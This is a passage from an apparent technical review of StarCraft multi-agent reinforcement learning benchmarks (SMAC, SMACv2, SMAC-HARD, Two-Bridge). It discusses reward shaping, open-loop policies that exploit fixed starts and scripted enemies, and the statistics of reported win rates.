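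The final reward is +25 for reaching the marker, +10 for killing all enemies, −10 for losing all Marines and −15 for running out of time. Panda and colleagues chose the larger reward for the marker because combat already provides more reward along the way. MaskPPO, the central controller, also loses one point for each of its own Marines that dies, while MAPPO and QMIX do not, so the same fight can give different returns under different algorithms.

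Killing a Marine with 45 hit points pays $0.05\times45+1=3.25$. Without the approach terms, the totals are:

| Outcome | 3 enemies | 5 enemies | 8 enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the marker without a fight | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Winning the fight without taking damage | 19.75 | 26.25 | 36 |
| Running out of time without a fight | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Losing the fight without dealing damage (MAPPO and QMIX) | −21.25 | −21.25 | −21.25 |

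The marker gives more reward than a flawless fight against three enemies, but far less than a flawless fight against eight, the fight the agent is least likely to win. The square law predicts that the agent would lose all five Marines in that fight after dealing about 1.8 Marines' worth of damage. For MAPPO and QMIX, that outcome gives a reward of roughly −15.5, almost the same as standing still until time runs out.

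Discounting changes these comparisons. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 300 steps away keeps $0.99^{300}\approx5\%$ of its value. The 25 points for reaching the marker are then worth about 1.2, as much as the group would get for immediately walking 1.2 units closer to it. At the start of an episode, the timeout penalty is 600 steps away and amounts to only about 0.04 points, while losing all five Marines after 100 steps without dealing any damage would subtract about 8. Early in an episode, an agent that cannot yet fight or find the marker therefore has little reason to avoid a timeout and a strong reason to avoid combat. This may contribute to the large number of timeouts, but Panda and colleagues did not test other discount factors or penalties.

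### Two problems with the approach terms

Discounting shrinks far-off rewards so much that the approach terms strongly influence what an agent does during a long march. The two consequences below follow from the published formula, but Panda and colleagues do not report them.

The first concerns the cliff. The formula measures distance in a straight line, but the Marines can only cross by a bridge. Suppose they stand 8 units to the left of the cliff, with the marker 8 units to the right of it, directly opposite. The nearest bridge is 15 units to the north. Counting only the marker's approach term, and treating the cliff as a thin line, the choices are:

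- **Walk straight ahead.** The distance to the marker falls from 16 to 8, so the group earns 8 points. It then stands at the foot of the cliff and cannot get any closer.
- **Walk directly to the bridge.** At the bridge, the marker is $\sqrt{8^2+15^2}=17$ units away. The group has lost 1 point, but after crossing it earns 12 more on the way to the edge of the marker's five-unit radius, and then the final 25.
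- **Walk to the cliff first and then to the bridge.** The distance rises from 8 to 17 along the cliff, so the group has to give up 9 points before it can earn anything more.

Crossing is still much better than waiting. If the whole march takes 40 steps, the final 25 points are worth about 17 at the start. But an agent that has never reached the marker has no experience of that reward. From the foot of the cliff, it loses reward with every step towards the bridge, so it may learn to stay where it is. It also keeps the 8 points when time runs out, which gives it a positive discounted return for an episode it lost.

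Replacing straight-line distance with walking distance over the bridges would remove this trap. Ng and colleagues also describe potentials based on subgoals, and the nearest bridge would be an obvious subgoal. Either change would make the task easier and affect how the results should be interpreted, because the agent would learn from the reward part of the route-finding that the map is meant to test.

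A second consequence is that the approach terms favour neither goal when the Marines stand on the straight line between the marker and a stationary enemy group. Each unit of distance they walk towards one goal takes them a unit away from the other, so one term is +1, the other is −1, and the total is zero in both directions.

More generally, the two terms together reward the Marines for reducing the sum of their distances to the marker and the enemy. This sum is smallest on the line segment between the two, and it is the same everywhere on that segment. The terms therefore draw the Marines to the segment but don't reward moving along it towards either one. This is most likely to matter when both goals are across the cliff, because a group that has just crossed a bridge may be between them.

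The final rewards still favour choosing a goal, and they lose little value over a short distance. An agent that has reached the marker many times should therefore be able to learn to go there. The cancellation is a bigger obstacle early in training, when the agent gets most of its guidance from the approach terms.

The cancellation could also explain the timeouts that Panda and colleagues attribute to indecision. An agent that receives no net reward for moving towards either goal could stall even if it were able to compare the two. The results are also consistent with the problem at the cliff, since agents did best when the marker was on their own side, where straight-line distance is a better guide to the route. But the march is also shorter there, which could explain the same result. Training some new agents with only the marker's approach term, and others with walking distance instead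 of straight-line distance, would help separate these explanations.

### What a high return says about skill

In some scenarios, the average return can show that a team sometimes wins. Marines do not regenerate, so a team that loses in 5m_vs_6m can earn at most about 12 points, even if the last enemy has a single hit point left. An average above 12 must therefore include some victories. Two-Bridge has no such fixed threshold, because the approach rewards depend on the starting positions. If both goals are far away, a group that walks 15 units closer to each earns 30 points and, after the timeout penalty, has an undiscounted return of +15 without achieving either goal.

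Even when a high return comes with a high win rate, the designer may have supplied part of the skill through the reward. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaced SMAC's shaped reward with one that measured, at each step, how closely the team's behaviour matched a tactic written as a logical formula. In the corridor scenario, the formula encouraged the Zealots to hold the narrow passage and deal damage from there. QMIX's median win rate rose from under 5% with the usual reward to as much as 60%, and images from the trained agents' games show them forming a line across the passage.

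This is good evidence that the agents can carry out the tactic while each sees only its own surroundings. But Samvelyan and colleagues designed corridor to test whether agents would learn to block the passage, and the reward used here already guided them to do so. Agents that reached 60% with SMAC's usual reward would have had to discover the tactic as well as carry it out.

The tactics also have to be written carefully. When Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of their focus-fire formula that encouraged agents to shoot at enemies, the win rate fell to almost zero. Another formula encouraged a team of Marines to retreat, and the team learned to avoid all casualties. Its reward was a good measure of how well it stayed out of danger, but a researcher would need the win rate to tell whether it could also fight.

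## Fixed starts and scripted opponents

Agents can win a SMAC scenario without observing the fight, because every episode begins with the same units in the same places and the enemy follows the same script. If the agents also repeat their own orders, the fight unfolds in almost the same way each time. The best order for a given Marine at step 12 is then almost always the same, so a policy can choose it from little more than the step number.

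Researchers call a policy open-loop if its only inputs are the time step and the identity of the unit it controls. A closed-loop policy chooses actions based on observations of the game. In a game without randomness, the best open-loop policy does as well as the best closed-loop one, because the agents can replay the best sequence of orders.

Randomness makes a replayed plan less reliable. Suppose a 30-step plan works only if every step goes as it did in training. If each step has a 99% chance of doing so, the whole plan works in $0.99^{30} \approx 74\%$ of episodes. At 95% per step, it works in only 21%. Actual fights allow more deviation than this, because a team with strength to spare can still win after a few wasted shots. Replaying should therefore work best when the game has little randomness and the team is stronger than it needs to be to win.

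### Playing by the clock

Ellis and colleagues tested how well open-loop policies do in SMAC. They trained two versions each of MAPPO and QMIX. One received the usual observations plus the time step, and the open-loop version received only the time step and the unit's number. Both versions could use the full state of the battle during training, as usual. The researchers trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved. Each result averages three seeds.

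| Result of the open-loop policies | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with normal observations | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| At least one algorithm won often, but clearly less than with normal observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m, MMM2 |
| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither algorithm learned a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z, corridor |

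Both sides have the same army on all four maps in the first row, while the agents are outnumbered on all four in the last row, where a wasted shot probably hurts them more. But the agents are also outnumbered on 27m_vs_30m, which SMAC's designers rated super hard, and the open-loop win rate there is high. This suggests that much of the map's difficulty is in finding a good sequence of orders rather than in reacting to the fight.

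The failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because an algorithm can fail on a map that doesn't require observations. MAPPO failed on 2c_vs_64zg, but QMIX found a sequence that works there. Working sequences may also exist for some of the four maps where both algorithms failed.

The successful policies still got some information from the action mask. Suppose every Marine always prefers to attack enemy one, then enemy two, then enemy three. With the mask, this fixed order produces focus fire, in which Marines near the enemy shoot at enemy one until it dies and then switch to enemy two.

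Ellis and colleagues also measured how much QMIX's value estimates depend on what is happening in the fight. They trained QMIX normally and recorded 12,288 episodes for each trained policy. They then trained a new network to predict the original network's team value at each step of these episodes from inputs with all information about both armies set to zero.

The typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. Even with all features visible, the new network's error was about 2% on 2c_vs_64zg and 14% on 5m_vs_6m. Hiding all features added at most 7 percentage points to the error on any SMAC map.

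This is weaker evidence than the open-loop win rates. A team that wins the same way every time also collects its reward on the same schedule, so elapsed time is enough to predict how much reward is left. But choosing an action can depend on much smaller differences in value. If attacking enemy three is worth 15.0 and attacking enemy four is worth 15.5, a network with a 5–10% error could predict the value of the fight well and still fail to identify the better target.

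### New teams in new places

In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues made three changes to prevent agents from winning by memory:

- **Random teams.** The game draws the type of each unit from three types per race, which for the Terrans are Marines, Marauders and Medivacs. If the teams are the same size, the enemy gets the same types as the agents. If the enemy has extra units, the game draws those separately.
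- **Random positions.** In "reflect" starts, the agents appear at random points on one side of the map and the enemies appear at the mirror-image points. In "surround" starts, the agents appear in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.
- **Real ranges.** Units see and shoot as far as they do in the normal game, apart from the minimum attack range for close-range units.

With five units and three types, there are $3^5 = 243$ ways to assign types to the agents, not counting positions. An agent that controls a Marine in one episode may control a Medivac in the next, so a memorised list of attack orders helps little.

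SMACv2 has 15 scenarios. Each race has three fights with equal numbers (5, 10 or 20 units per side) and two with unequal numbers (10 against 11 and 20 against 23). Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX (a value-based relative of QMIX) for 10 million steps with three seeds. They also trained an open-loop version of MAPPO.

The open-loop policy did not learn well on any map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. QMIX generally did best, finishing far ahead of MAPPO on two of the Protoss maps and close to it elsewhere. MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended, so longer training might have changed the ranking. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, which suggests that global information during training helped little.

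When the armies were equal in size, the algorithms' win rates were roughly even, and the number of units made little difference. When the agents were outnumbered, their win rates were very low, especially with 20 units against 23. By the square law, 20 identical soldiers must each be $(23/20)^2 \approx 1.32$ times as effective as the enemy's to match 23. In 5m_vs_6m the factor is 1.44, yet Yu and colleagues' best agents won 89% of their games there. The numerical disadvantage alone therefore doesn't explain the low win rates in SMACv2. Agents in SMACv2 also face a different army and starting position in each episode. Ellis and colleagues tested these changes separately and found that random unit types and random positions together accounted for the difficulty.

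The failure of the open-loop policy is strong evidence that SMACv2 requires agents to observe something, but what they need to observe could be simple. For example, a policy that always attacks the nearest enemy is closed-loop, but it only needs to know where the enemies are. The value test gives some evidence that agents use more than this. Hiding all features raised the error by at least 12 percentage points on every SMACv2 map tested, and enemy health was the most important single feature.

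SMACv2 also gives agents only limited novelty. It draws unit types with the same probabilities in training and testing, so the tests use new combinations of familiar units.

### When hidden information matters

Random starts are also necessary for hidden information to matter. SMAC limits what each unit can see, but if the enemy is always in the same place, agents can learn its position from earlier episodes. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that affects what another agent should do, and the other agent doesn't know it and can't work it out from its own observations.

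Suppose one Marine sees a badly wounded enemy that its teammate cannot see. The missing information matters only if it would change the teammate's target, and it matters little if the teammate can step forward and see the enemy for itself. In SMAC, units can see further than they can shoot and the armies start close together, so agents can usually get the information they need by stepping forward.

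SMACv2's hidden-information variant blocks that solution because, once one agent has spotted an enemy, each of the others can see it only with probability $p$, even at close range. With six agents and $p = 0.5$, an average of 3.5 agents can see a spotted enemy, but all six can see it only $(1/2)^5 \approx 3\%$ of the time. When the team tries to concentrate its fire, some members usually cannot see the target, which may be why agents did little better with $p = 0.5$ than with $p = 0$.

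A unit could solve this by copying the target of a teammate that can see the enemy, since SMAC's observations include the last orders of visible teammates. The team would then use attack orders as signals. Ellis and colleagues designed the variant to encourage this kind of implicit communication. The gap between $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ was generally smaller for QMIX than for MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues suggest that QMIX may make better use of the full state during training.

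### SMACv2 in recent research

SMACv2 has not replaced the original suite. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jo, Lee and Han (2026) introduce an algorithm called S2Q and compare it with other methods mainly on six difficult SMAC maps with fixed starts. S2Q won 73% of its games on average, compared with 44% for QMIX. They report in an appendix that S2Q also beat all the other methods on SMACv2.

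Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) also use SMACv2 as a supplementary test in *MARPO*. Their modified version of MAPPO learned more steadily than the original and reached higher win rates across a range of maps. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both suites in its tests.

In *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) use the two suites to study learning from recorded games, where agents cannot try new actions during training. Their main comparison averages results from 18 datasets covering eight scenarios across both suites. This average doesn't show whether a method does better on SMACv2's random starts or only on SMAC's fixed ones. More generally, these papers use SMACv2 to rank algorithms, but a rank doesn't show how close an algorithm is to mastering the suite.

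### An enemy with one order

SMACv2 randomises the enemy's units and starting positions, but none of its three changes alters the instructions the enemy follows. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe its opponents as non-stationary.

According to SMAC's designers, StarCraft II's built-in AI controls the enemy at the "very difficult" level. Michalski and colleagues doubted this while building SMAClite, because the enemy's behaviour looked simple. They tested it on the scenarios MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor, using agents that chose random actions and keeping the random seed constant. Changing the difficulty level did not affect the enemy's behaviour, and the agents' rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player from the game completely also changed nothing.

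Researchers who tested weak agents on only three maps concluded that each map file gives the enemy units a single order, to march to a certain point, usually where the agents start, and attack anything they meet on the way. The game's automatic targeting rules control the rest of their behaviour. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of order in the map files themselves. The enemy therefore has no plan that it could change, so wounded units don't retreat and the army doesn't regroup when the agents split it.

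Agents can exploit fixed starts and scripted opponents. Deng and colleagues describe a trick that many trained teams use on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where eight agents face nine enemies. The agents first hide. Some of the enemies reach the agents' starting point, find nobody to attack and get stuck there. The agents then kill them separately.

The square law gives a rough idea of how much this helps. If all the soldiers were identical, eight would lose to nine fighting together, because $8^2 = 64$ is less than $9^2 = 81$. But if three of the nine were stuck elsewhere, the agents could fight six first and three later. The enemy's total strength would then be $6^2 + 3^2 = 45$, and the agents would win with about four survivors. SMAC rates this map super hard, but a high win rate on it may come partly from one flaw in the enemy's orders.

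Agents can also exploit the targeting rules. In 2m_vs_1z, two Marines fight one Zealot, which tends to go after whichever Marine is attacking. The Marines can keep the Zealot running between them by taking turns to shoot. If the Zealot stayed on one target, that Marine would have to kite continuously while the other fired.

In Two-Bridge, the enemy stands still until provoked, so the agent always decides when the fight begins. It can gather all five Marines before attacking and faces no risk of ambush on a bridge. A policy that wins under these conditions might do badly against an enemy that patrols or guards the bridges.

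Scripted enemies can be more responsive than this. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 12 StarCraft II scenarios based on classical Chinese stratagems. In one, 14 enemy units attack the agents' main building while the agents' seven Zealots are too far away to save it. When the Zealots approach the enemy's base, a trigger in the map makes all the attackers turn back to defend it. The faster attackers arrive first, so the Zealots don't have to fight all 14 at once.

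An agent has to discover this reaction to win as intended, and simply marching at the enemy army will probably fail. But the enemy reacts the same way every time, so an agent that finds where the trigger is can use it in every episode without understanding why a threatened enemy would retreat.

### Several scripts instead of one

Deng and colleagues created SMAC-HARD to train and test agents against more than one enemy strategy. They first tested QMIX and MAPPO on 10m_vs_11m with two simple scripts, one in which the enemies attack the nearest agent and one in which they attack the weakest. Both methods learned to beat either script almost every time within 2 million steps. When the game chose one of the two scripts at random for each fight, QMIX won only 37% of fights and MAPPO 39%.

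The two scripts call for different tactics. When enemies attack the nearest agent, a wounded Marine should step back so that a healthier one takes the damage. Deng and colleagues found that against enemies that attack the weakest agent, the wounded Marine should instead move forward and draw their fire while its teammates shoot. Agents facing the mixture have to work out which script the enemies are following, and they may lose the fight first.

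Without adapting, a team that always beat one script and always lost to the other would win about 50% of games against an even mixture. In both cases, the agents failed to reach this level within 2 million steps, so the problem was not just that they couldn't tell the scripts apart. Training against both seems to have prevented them from learning a good response to either.

For the full suite, Deng and colleagues used large language models to plan enemy strategies, write them as code and improve them after trial battles. The game picks among the finished scripts at random, with equal probabilities by default. The researchers trained several algorithms against these mixtures of scripts for 10 million steps. In a separate test, they trained agents against SMAC's usual enemy and then ran them against the mixtures without further training. The table shows win rates for some of the maps.

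| Map | QMIX, trained on the mixture | QMIX, trained on SMAC | MAPPO, trained on the mixture | MAPPO, trained on SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 68% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 2s3z | 41% | 5% | 87% | 12% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99% | 34% | 99% | 41% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 79% | 75% | 99% | 45% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34% | 53% | 94% | 54% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 79% | 62% | 97% | 34% |
| MMM2 | 28% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
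| corridor | 31% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

According to Deng and colleagues, almost all of these algorithms win close to 100% of games on the original SMAC with the same number of training steps. On 2m_vs_1z, where the new Zealot sticks to its target, all five algorithms trained on the mixture won 0% of games.

Agents that kited Zealots kept more of their skill than most when they faced new scripts. Deng and colleagues argue that agents in SMAC can beat three Zealots by fighting aggressively but must learn strict kiting to beat four or five, and that kiting also works against other scripts. They say that win rates against the new scripts rise with the number of Zealots. The argument is plausible, but only two of the four algorithms, MAPPO and QPLEX, fit this pattern. QMIX did best against four Zealots, and HAPPO (another relative of PPO) won 37% of games against three and none against four or five.

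On 3s_vs_5z, QMIX even did better after training on SMAC than after training on the mixture it was tested on. Varied opponents can make learning so difficult that the agents never master the basic technique. Training against a single opponent first and adding others later might avoid this.

The new scripts may not be the only cause of the zeros. On 3m, where three Marines fight three, QMIX agents trained on SMAC won only 1% against the new scripts, which is remarkably low for an even fight. Deng and colleagues also rewrote part of SMAC's software and changed the maps so that two players could give orders, and these changes may have caused some of the drop. Running the same agents in the new software against the old attack order would separate the two effects. The software can't be the whole explanation, though, because QMIX still won 75% on 3s_vs_4z.

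Later algorithms have improved on some of these scores. After training on the mixtures, Wu and colleagues' MARPO won 74% of battles on 10m_vs_11m, 87% on 3s5z and 97% on 2c_vs_64zg. But they tested only six maps, none of which SMAC's designers rated super hard. Jo and colleagues report that S2Q beat the other methods they tested against mixed scripts.

SMAC-HARD also lets a second learning team control the enemy, with the same kinds of observations and orders as the first. Leroy and colleagues had already modified SMAC this way in 2022 and trained both teams at once on 3m and 3s5z. If time runs out in their version, the team with more hit points left wins. A learning opponent can stop falling for a trick, so agents can't rely on it forever. But a 50% win rate against such an opponent may mean both teams are excellent or both are terrible, so researchers still need some fixed opponents to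 measure progress.

### Opponents the agents have never met

Agents trained on a mixture of scripts can still memorise a response to each one. A stricter test keeps some opponents out of training. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) did this in an extended version of SMAC-HARD. The opponents included the built-in one and teams trained with QMIX and two related algorithms. In the "seen" condition, agents met the same opponents in training and testing, while in the "unseen" condition they were tested only against opponents absent from training.

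SLICR's agents try to recognise their opponent during the fight. A network turns each agent's own past observations and actions into a short list of numbers, and training teaches it to make these numbers useful for predicting what the opponents see and do. The agent's policy takes the numbers as an additional input. The researchers also trained a version that looks for a single strategy against all opponents and does not use this extra input. These are the median win rates:

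| Map | Recognising the opponent, seen | Recognising the opponent, unseen | Single strategy, seen | Single strategy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99% | 89% | 96% | 87% |
| 2s3z | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 100% | 86% | 98% | 87% |

These agents coped with new opponents much better than Deng and colleagues' agents did after training against one enemy. But recognising the opponent helped little. Against unseen opponents, the single strategy was at most six percentage points behind, and on 3s_vs_3z it was one point ahead. One solid way of fighting seems to work against most of the opponents on these maps.

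On 3s_vs_3z, LIAM, an earlier method for modelling opponents, rarely won against unseen opponents. SLICR did better, but it also calculates its reward from a logical formula that describes what the agents should achieve. The version of SLICR without opponent recognition did just as well on this map, so the reward probably explains much more of SLICR's lead over LIAM than opponent recognition does.

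All three maps are fairly easy and give both sides equal numbers of units. The unseen opponents may also resemble the seen ones, since similar algorithms produced them. A harder test would use opponents with clearly different plans on maps such as 5m_vs_6m, where the agents can make fewer mistakes and still win.

### What fixed conditions are good for

A fixed scenario is still useful for testing whether an algorithm can discover a technique. If agents must kite for 100 steps before they see any benefit, learning to do so is an achievement, even if they could later replay the sequence from memory. But it doesn't show that the agents can kite from a different starting point or against a different enemy.

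Fixed conditions also reduce the computing time that experiments need. Michalski and colleagues measured about 0.013 seconds per environment step for SMAC's 3s5z, excluding the time agents take to choose actions. At that speed, 10 million steps take 36 hours in a single copy of the game, and five seeds take a week and a half if they run one after another and learning adds 40% to the time. The faster version of SMAClite needs 0.007 seconds per step and a sixth of the memory. Varied conditions also tend to require more steps. On 10m_vs_11m, 2 million steps were enough to master either simple script, but QMIX was still at 68% after 10 million steps against SMAC-HARD's mixture.

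Repeatability helps researchers find causes. Because everything else in the fight stayed the same, Michalski and colleagues could show that the difficulty setting had no effect. If the teams and positions had changed between runs, those changes could have caused a small difference in reward. Fixed maps also let researchers compare a new algorithm with published results going back to 2019, although differences in tuning and software versions make these comparisons less exact than they look.

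A test can also be too varied to be informative. Deng and colleagues suggest that SMACv2 may be too hard for existing methods, and if every algorithm loses almost every game with 20 units against 23, researchers cannot tell which algorithm is better. Ellis and colleagues recommend using several benchmarks where possible. Researchers who stay with fixed maps could at least train an open-loop policy alongside their normal agents. If the open-loop policy wins just as often, the map does not test whether agents can react to what they see.

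## How performance is measured

If one paper reports a win rate of 84% on a map and another reports 94%, the second paper's agents may be better, but the gap could also come from luck in a small number of test games, longer training, more careful tuning or a different version of StarCraft II.

### The standard test

Most SMAC papers follow a procedure that Samvelyan and colleagues proposed in 2019. Researchers pause training every 10,000 steps and have the team play 32 test games, in which each unit takes the action with the highest estimated value, without exploring. The share of games won is the test win rate. Researchers repeat the training with five random seeds and report the median and interquartile range of the five win rates. Samvelyan and colleagues chose five runs as a compromise between computing time and statistical reliability, since each run took 8 to 16 hours on a graphics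 card.

A win rate from 32 games changes in steps of 1/32, or about 3.1 percentage points. This is why figures such as 96.9% (31 wins) and 93.8% (30 wins) keep turning up in the results. If a team's true chance of winning is $p$ and it plays $n$ independent games, the standard error of its measured win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a team with a true win rate of $p = 0.5$, tested over $n = 32$ games, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points. About 95% of measured win rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin of error is about 17 points in either direction. The same team could score 35% in one test and 65% in the next. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 games.

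The formula is misleading when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. It gives a margin of error of zero for a team that loses all 32 games, but a team with a true win rate of 9% would lose all 32 about one time in twenty.

The reported win rate also depends on which tests are used. For their final results, Samvelyan and colleagues report the highest median from the last 250,000 steps, the best of about 25 tests. Suppose the agents have stopped improving and all five runs have a true win rate of 50%. The median of five test results then has a standard error of about 4.7 points, and the highest of 25 such medians will be about 59% on average. Yu and colleagues avoid this bias by taking the median of each seed's last ten tests.

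### Why 96 games are not 96 trials

Panda and colleagues adapt this procedure for Two-Bridge. They save the policy every 50,000 steps and later have each saved version play 32 games without exploration. For their final results, they combine the games played by the last policy from each of three seeds, for a total of 96 games per algorithm and configuration.

If these 96 games were independent trials, the margin of error at a 50% win rate would be 10 percentage points. But each group of 32 games comes from a single policy, so if one training run happened to go badly, it would affect all 32 of its games.

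Suppose an algorithm produces policies with an average true win rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points between seeds. The variance of the combined win rate is then

$$\frac{0.20^2}{3} + \frac{0.21}{96} \approx 0.0133 + 0.0022 = 0.0155$$

The first term reflects having only three training runs, and the second having only 96 test games. (The 0.21 is the average of $p(1-p)$ when $p$ varies this much.) The standard error is 12.5 points and the margin of error about 24. Sixteen separately trained policies playing one game each would tell us as much about the algorithm as these 96 games. Playing a million more games with the same three policies would reduce the margin only to 23 points, while training with ten seeds and playing 32 games with each resulting policy would reduce it to 13.

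A spread of 20 points is realistic on difficult maps. Yu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 33 points for IPPO across six seeds on 6h_vs_8z, although it was below 3 on most easy maps. The 96 games do give a fairly precise estimate, but only of how well those three particular policies play.

Samvelyan and colleagues recommend the median because outliers affect it less than they affect the mean. But the median can hide failed training runs, which readers may need to know about. Yu and colleagues list a median of 100% on bane_vs_bane for the RODE algorithm, with a standard deviation of 46 points. Some of those runs must have failed badly, and a researcher who can do only one run could easily get one of the failures.

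### From 1% to 100% on the same maps

In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues rated five SMAC maps super hard because every algorithm they tried did poorly on them or made progress on only some. Two years later, agents were winning most of their games on all five. The table shows QMIX's win rates in 2019, then its win rates before and after tuning from *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021). The last two columns come from Yu and colleagues.

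| Map | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX before tuning, 2021 | QMIX after tuning, 2021 | QMIX in the MAPPO study | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 70% | 84% | 90% | 76% | 89% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 87% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 69% | 98% | 100% | 88% | 91% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49% | 56% | 100% | 39% | 94% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2% | 3% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
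| 6h_vs_8z | 3% | 0% | 93% | 9% | 88% |
| corridor | 1% | 0% | 100% | 84% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about tuning. They kept the algorithm the same and searched for better training settings on each map. On corridor, the win rate rose by 100 percentage points when they switched to Adam, a different rule for adjusting the network's weights, and collected games in parallel. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, widening the network from 64 to 256 units raised the win rate by 18 percentage points.

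The length of the exploration period also made a large difference. QMIX's units start training by choosing actions at random, and the share of random actions gradually falls to 5%. Lengthening this period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z, but a million steps made training collapse.

Hu and colleagues chose these settings using results on the same maps, so the tuned scores show the best QMIX can do when it is optimised for a single map. In a second experiment, they searched for settings on only two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and used those settings on almost every map. QMIX still won 100% of battles on corridor and 84% on 6h_vs_8z, so most of the improvement did not depend on tuning for each map.

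They also tested the new settings on other algorithms, including several that their inventors had presented as improvements on QMIX. Averaged over nine hard and super hard maps, QMIX won 94% of its games, while three of these algorithms (Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX) won between 90% and 93%. VDN, an older method that adds up the units' values, won 90%. Its win rate rose from 0% in 2019 to 98% on corridor, from 0% to 100% on 27m_vs_30m, and from 1% to 96% on MMM2.

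Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms its successors, but the evidence is weak because the gaps are small and each result is the best median of only five runs. Almost all of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and without that map both average about 96–97%. The results do show that the successors' published advantages over QMIX largely disappeared once all the algorithms had well-chosen settings.

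Comparisons between QMIX and MAPPO also depend on which paper's scores are used. On 6h_vs_8z, Yu and colleagues found a gap of 79 points in MAPPO's favour, although they had searched for good settings for both. But Hu and colleagues' QMIX did at least as well on that map as Yu and colleagues' MAPPO. MAPPO's scores also differ between papers, as they do on corridor. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list 9% for MAPPO on 6h_vs_8z, while Yu and colleagues list 88%.

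These differences can change conclusions about how agents should learn. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that units did substantially worse on some hard maps when their value function received the full state of the battle instead of local observations. Yu and colleagues combined global information with each unit's own observations and found little difference from IPPO. How a value function receives global information may therefore matter more than whether it does.

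Longer training also explains part of the rise. MAPPO won 52% of its games on MMM2 when Yu and colleagues stopped training after the same number of steps as RODE, and 91% when they trained it for up to 10 million steps.

The game also changed. Hu and colleagues used version 4.10 of StarCraft II and warn that their scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones from version 4.6. The rise on MMM2 from 69% in 2019 to 98% before tuning is hard to explain because the game version, the amount of training and some settings all differed. The variation between papers can't all be attributed to tuning either, because researchers often don't report the details needed to check.

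### When everyone wins

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, collected the best win rate that any algorithm achieved each year on 14 popular SMAC maps. By 2021, the best win rate was at or near 100% on most of them and between 80% and 90% on the rest.

A map on which algorithms win nearly every game is a poor tool for ranking them. Suppose one team wins 97% of its games in the long run and another wins 99%. Each would have to play about 760 games for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 32 games each, the expected gap is less than one win. Researchers can still compare how quickly algorithms reach these high win rates, but that measures training efficiency rather than the quality of the final play.

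Once agents score near the maximum on most maps, the average over a suite depends mainly on the remaining few. A researcher can then change the ranking of algorithms by choosing which maps to include. Gorsane and colleagues showed this with the original data from 2019, where the same problem arose because some maps were too easy or too hard for both QMIX and VDN. QMIX was clearly better across all 14 maps. When they picked six maps spread across the difficulty levels, a typical selection for a paper, they found no difference in performance, and VDN learned faster.

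The choice of maps can change which algorithm scores higher. Over all 14 maps, the published win rates average 65% for QMIX and 53% for VDN. Over the six selected maps, the averages are 58% for QMIX and 59% for VDN, because the selection leaves out MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg, where QMIX had its largest leads.

### What papers leave out

Gorsane and colleagues checked how 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on cooperative multi-agent learning described their tests. About half of them used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC).

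| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Stated the length of training | 87% |
| Stated the number of independent runs | 71% |
| Gave a measure of spread | 65% |
| Published their code | 48% |
| Removed parts of a method to see which ones mattered | 44% |
| Stated the number of test games | 35% |
| Stated how often they tested | 27% |
| Used a statistical test | 1% (one paper) |

Without the number of test games, a reader cannot calculate even the simple margin of error above. Missing details also make it hard to explain why results differ. Gorsane and colleagues compared QMIX's published scores on MMM2 and found that the game version and the length of training explained some of the variation. But scores still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they mentioned.

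Under a proposed standard protocol, researchers would train each algorithm with ten seeds and test it every 10,000 steps with 32 games. The best policy from each run would then play 320 new games. Methods like QMIX would get 2 million training steps, and methods like PPO would get 20 million. Researchers would report returns as well as win rates, with 95% confidence intervals, and publish all settings, code and raw results. Benchmark designers would fix a compulsory set of maps so that researchers couldn't choose favourable ones.

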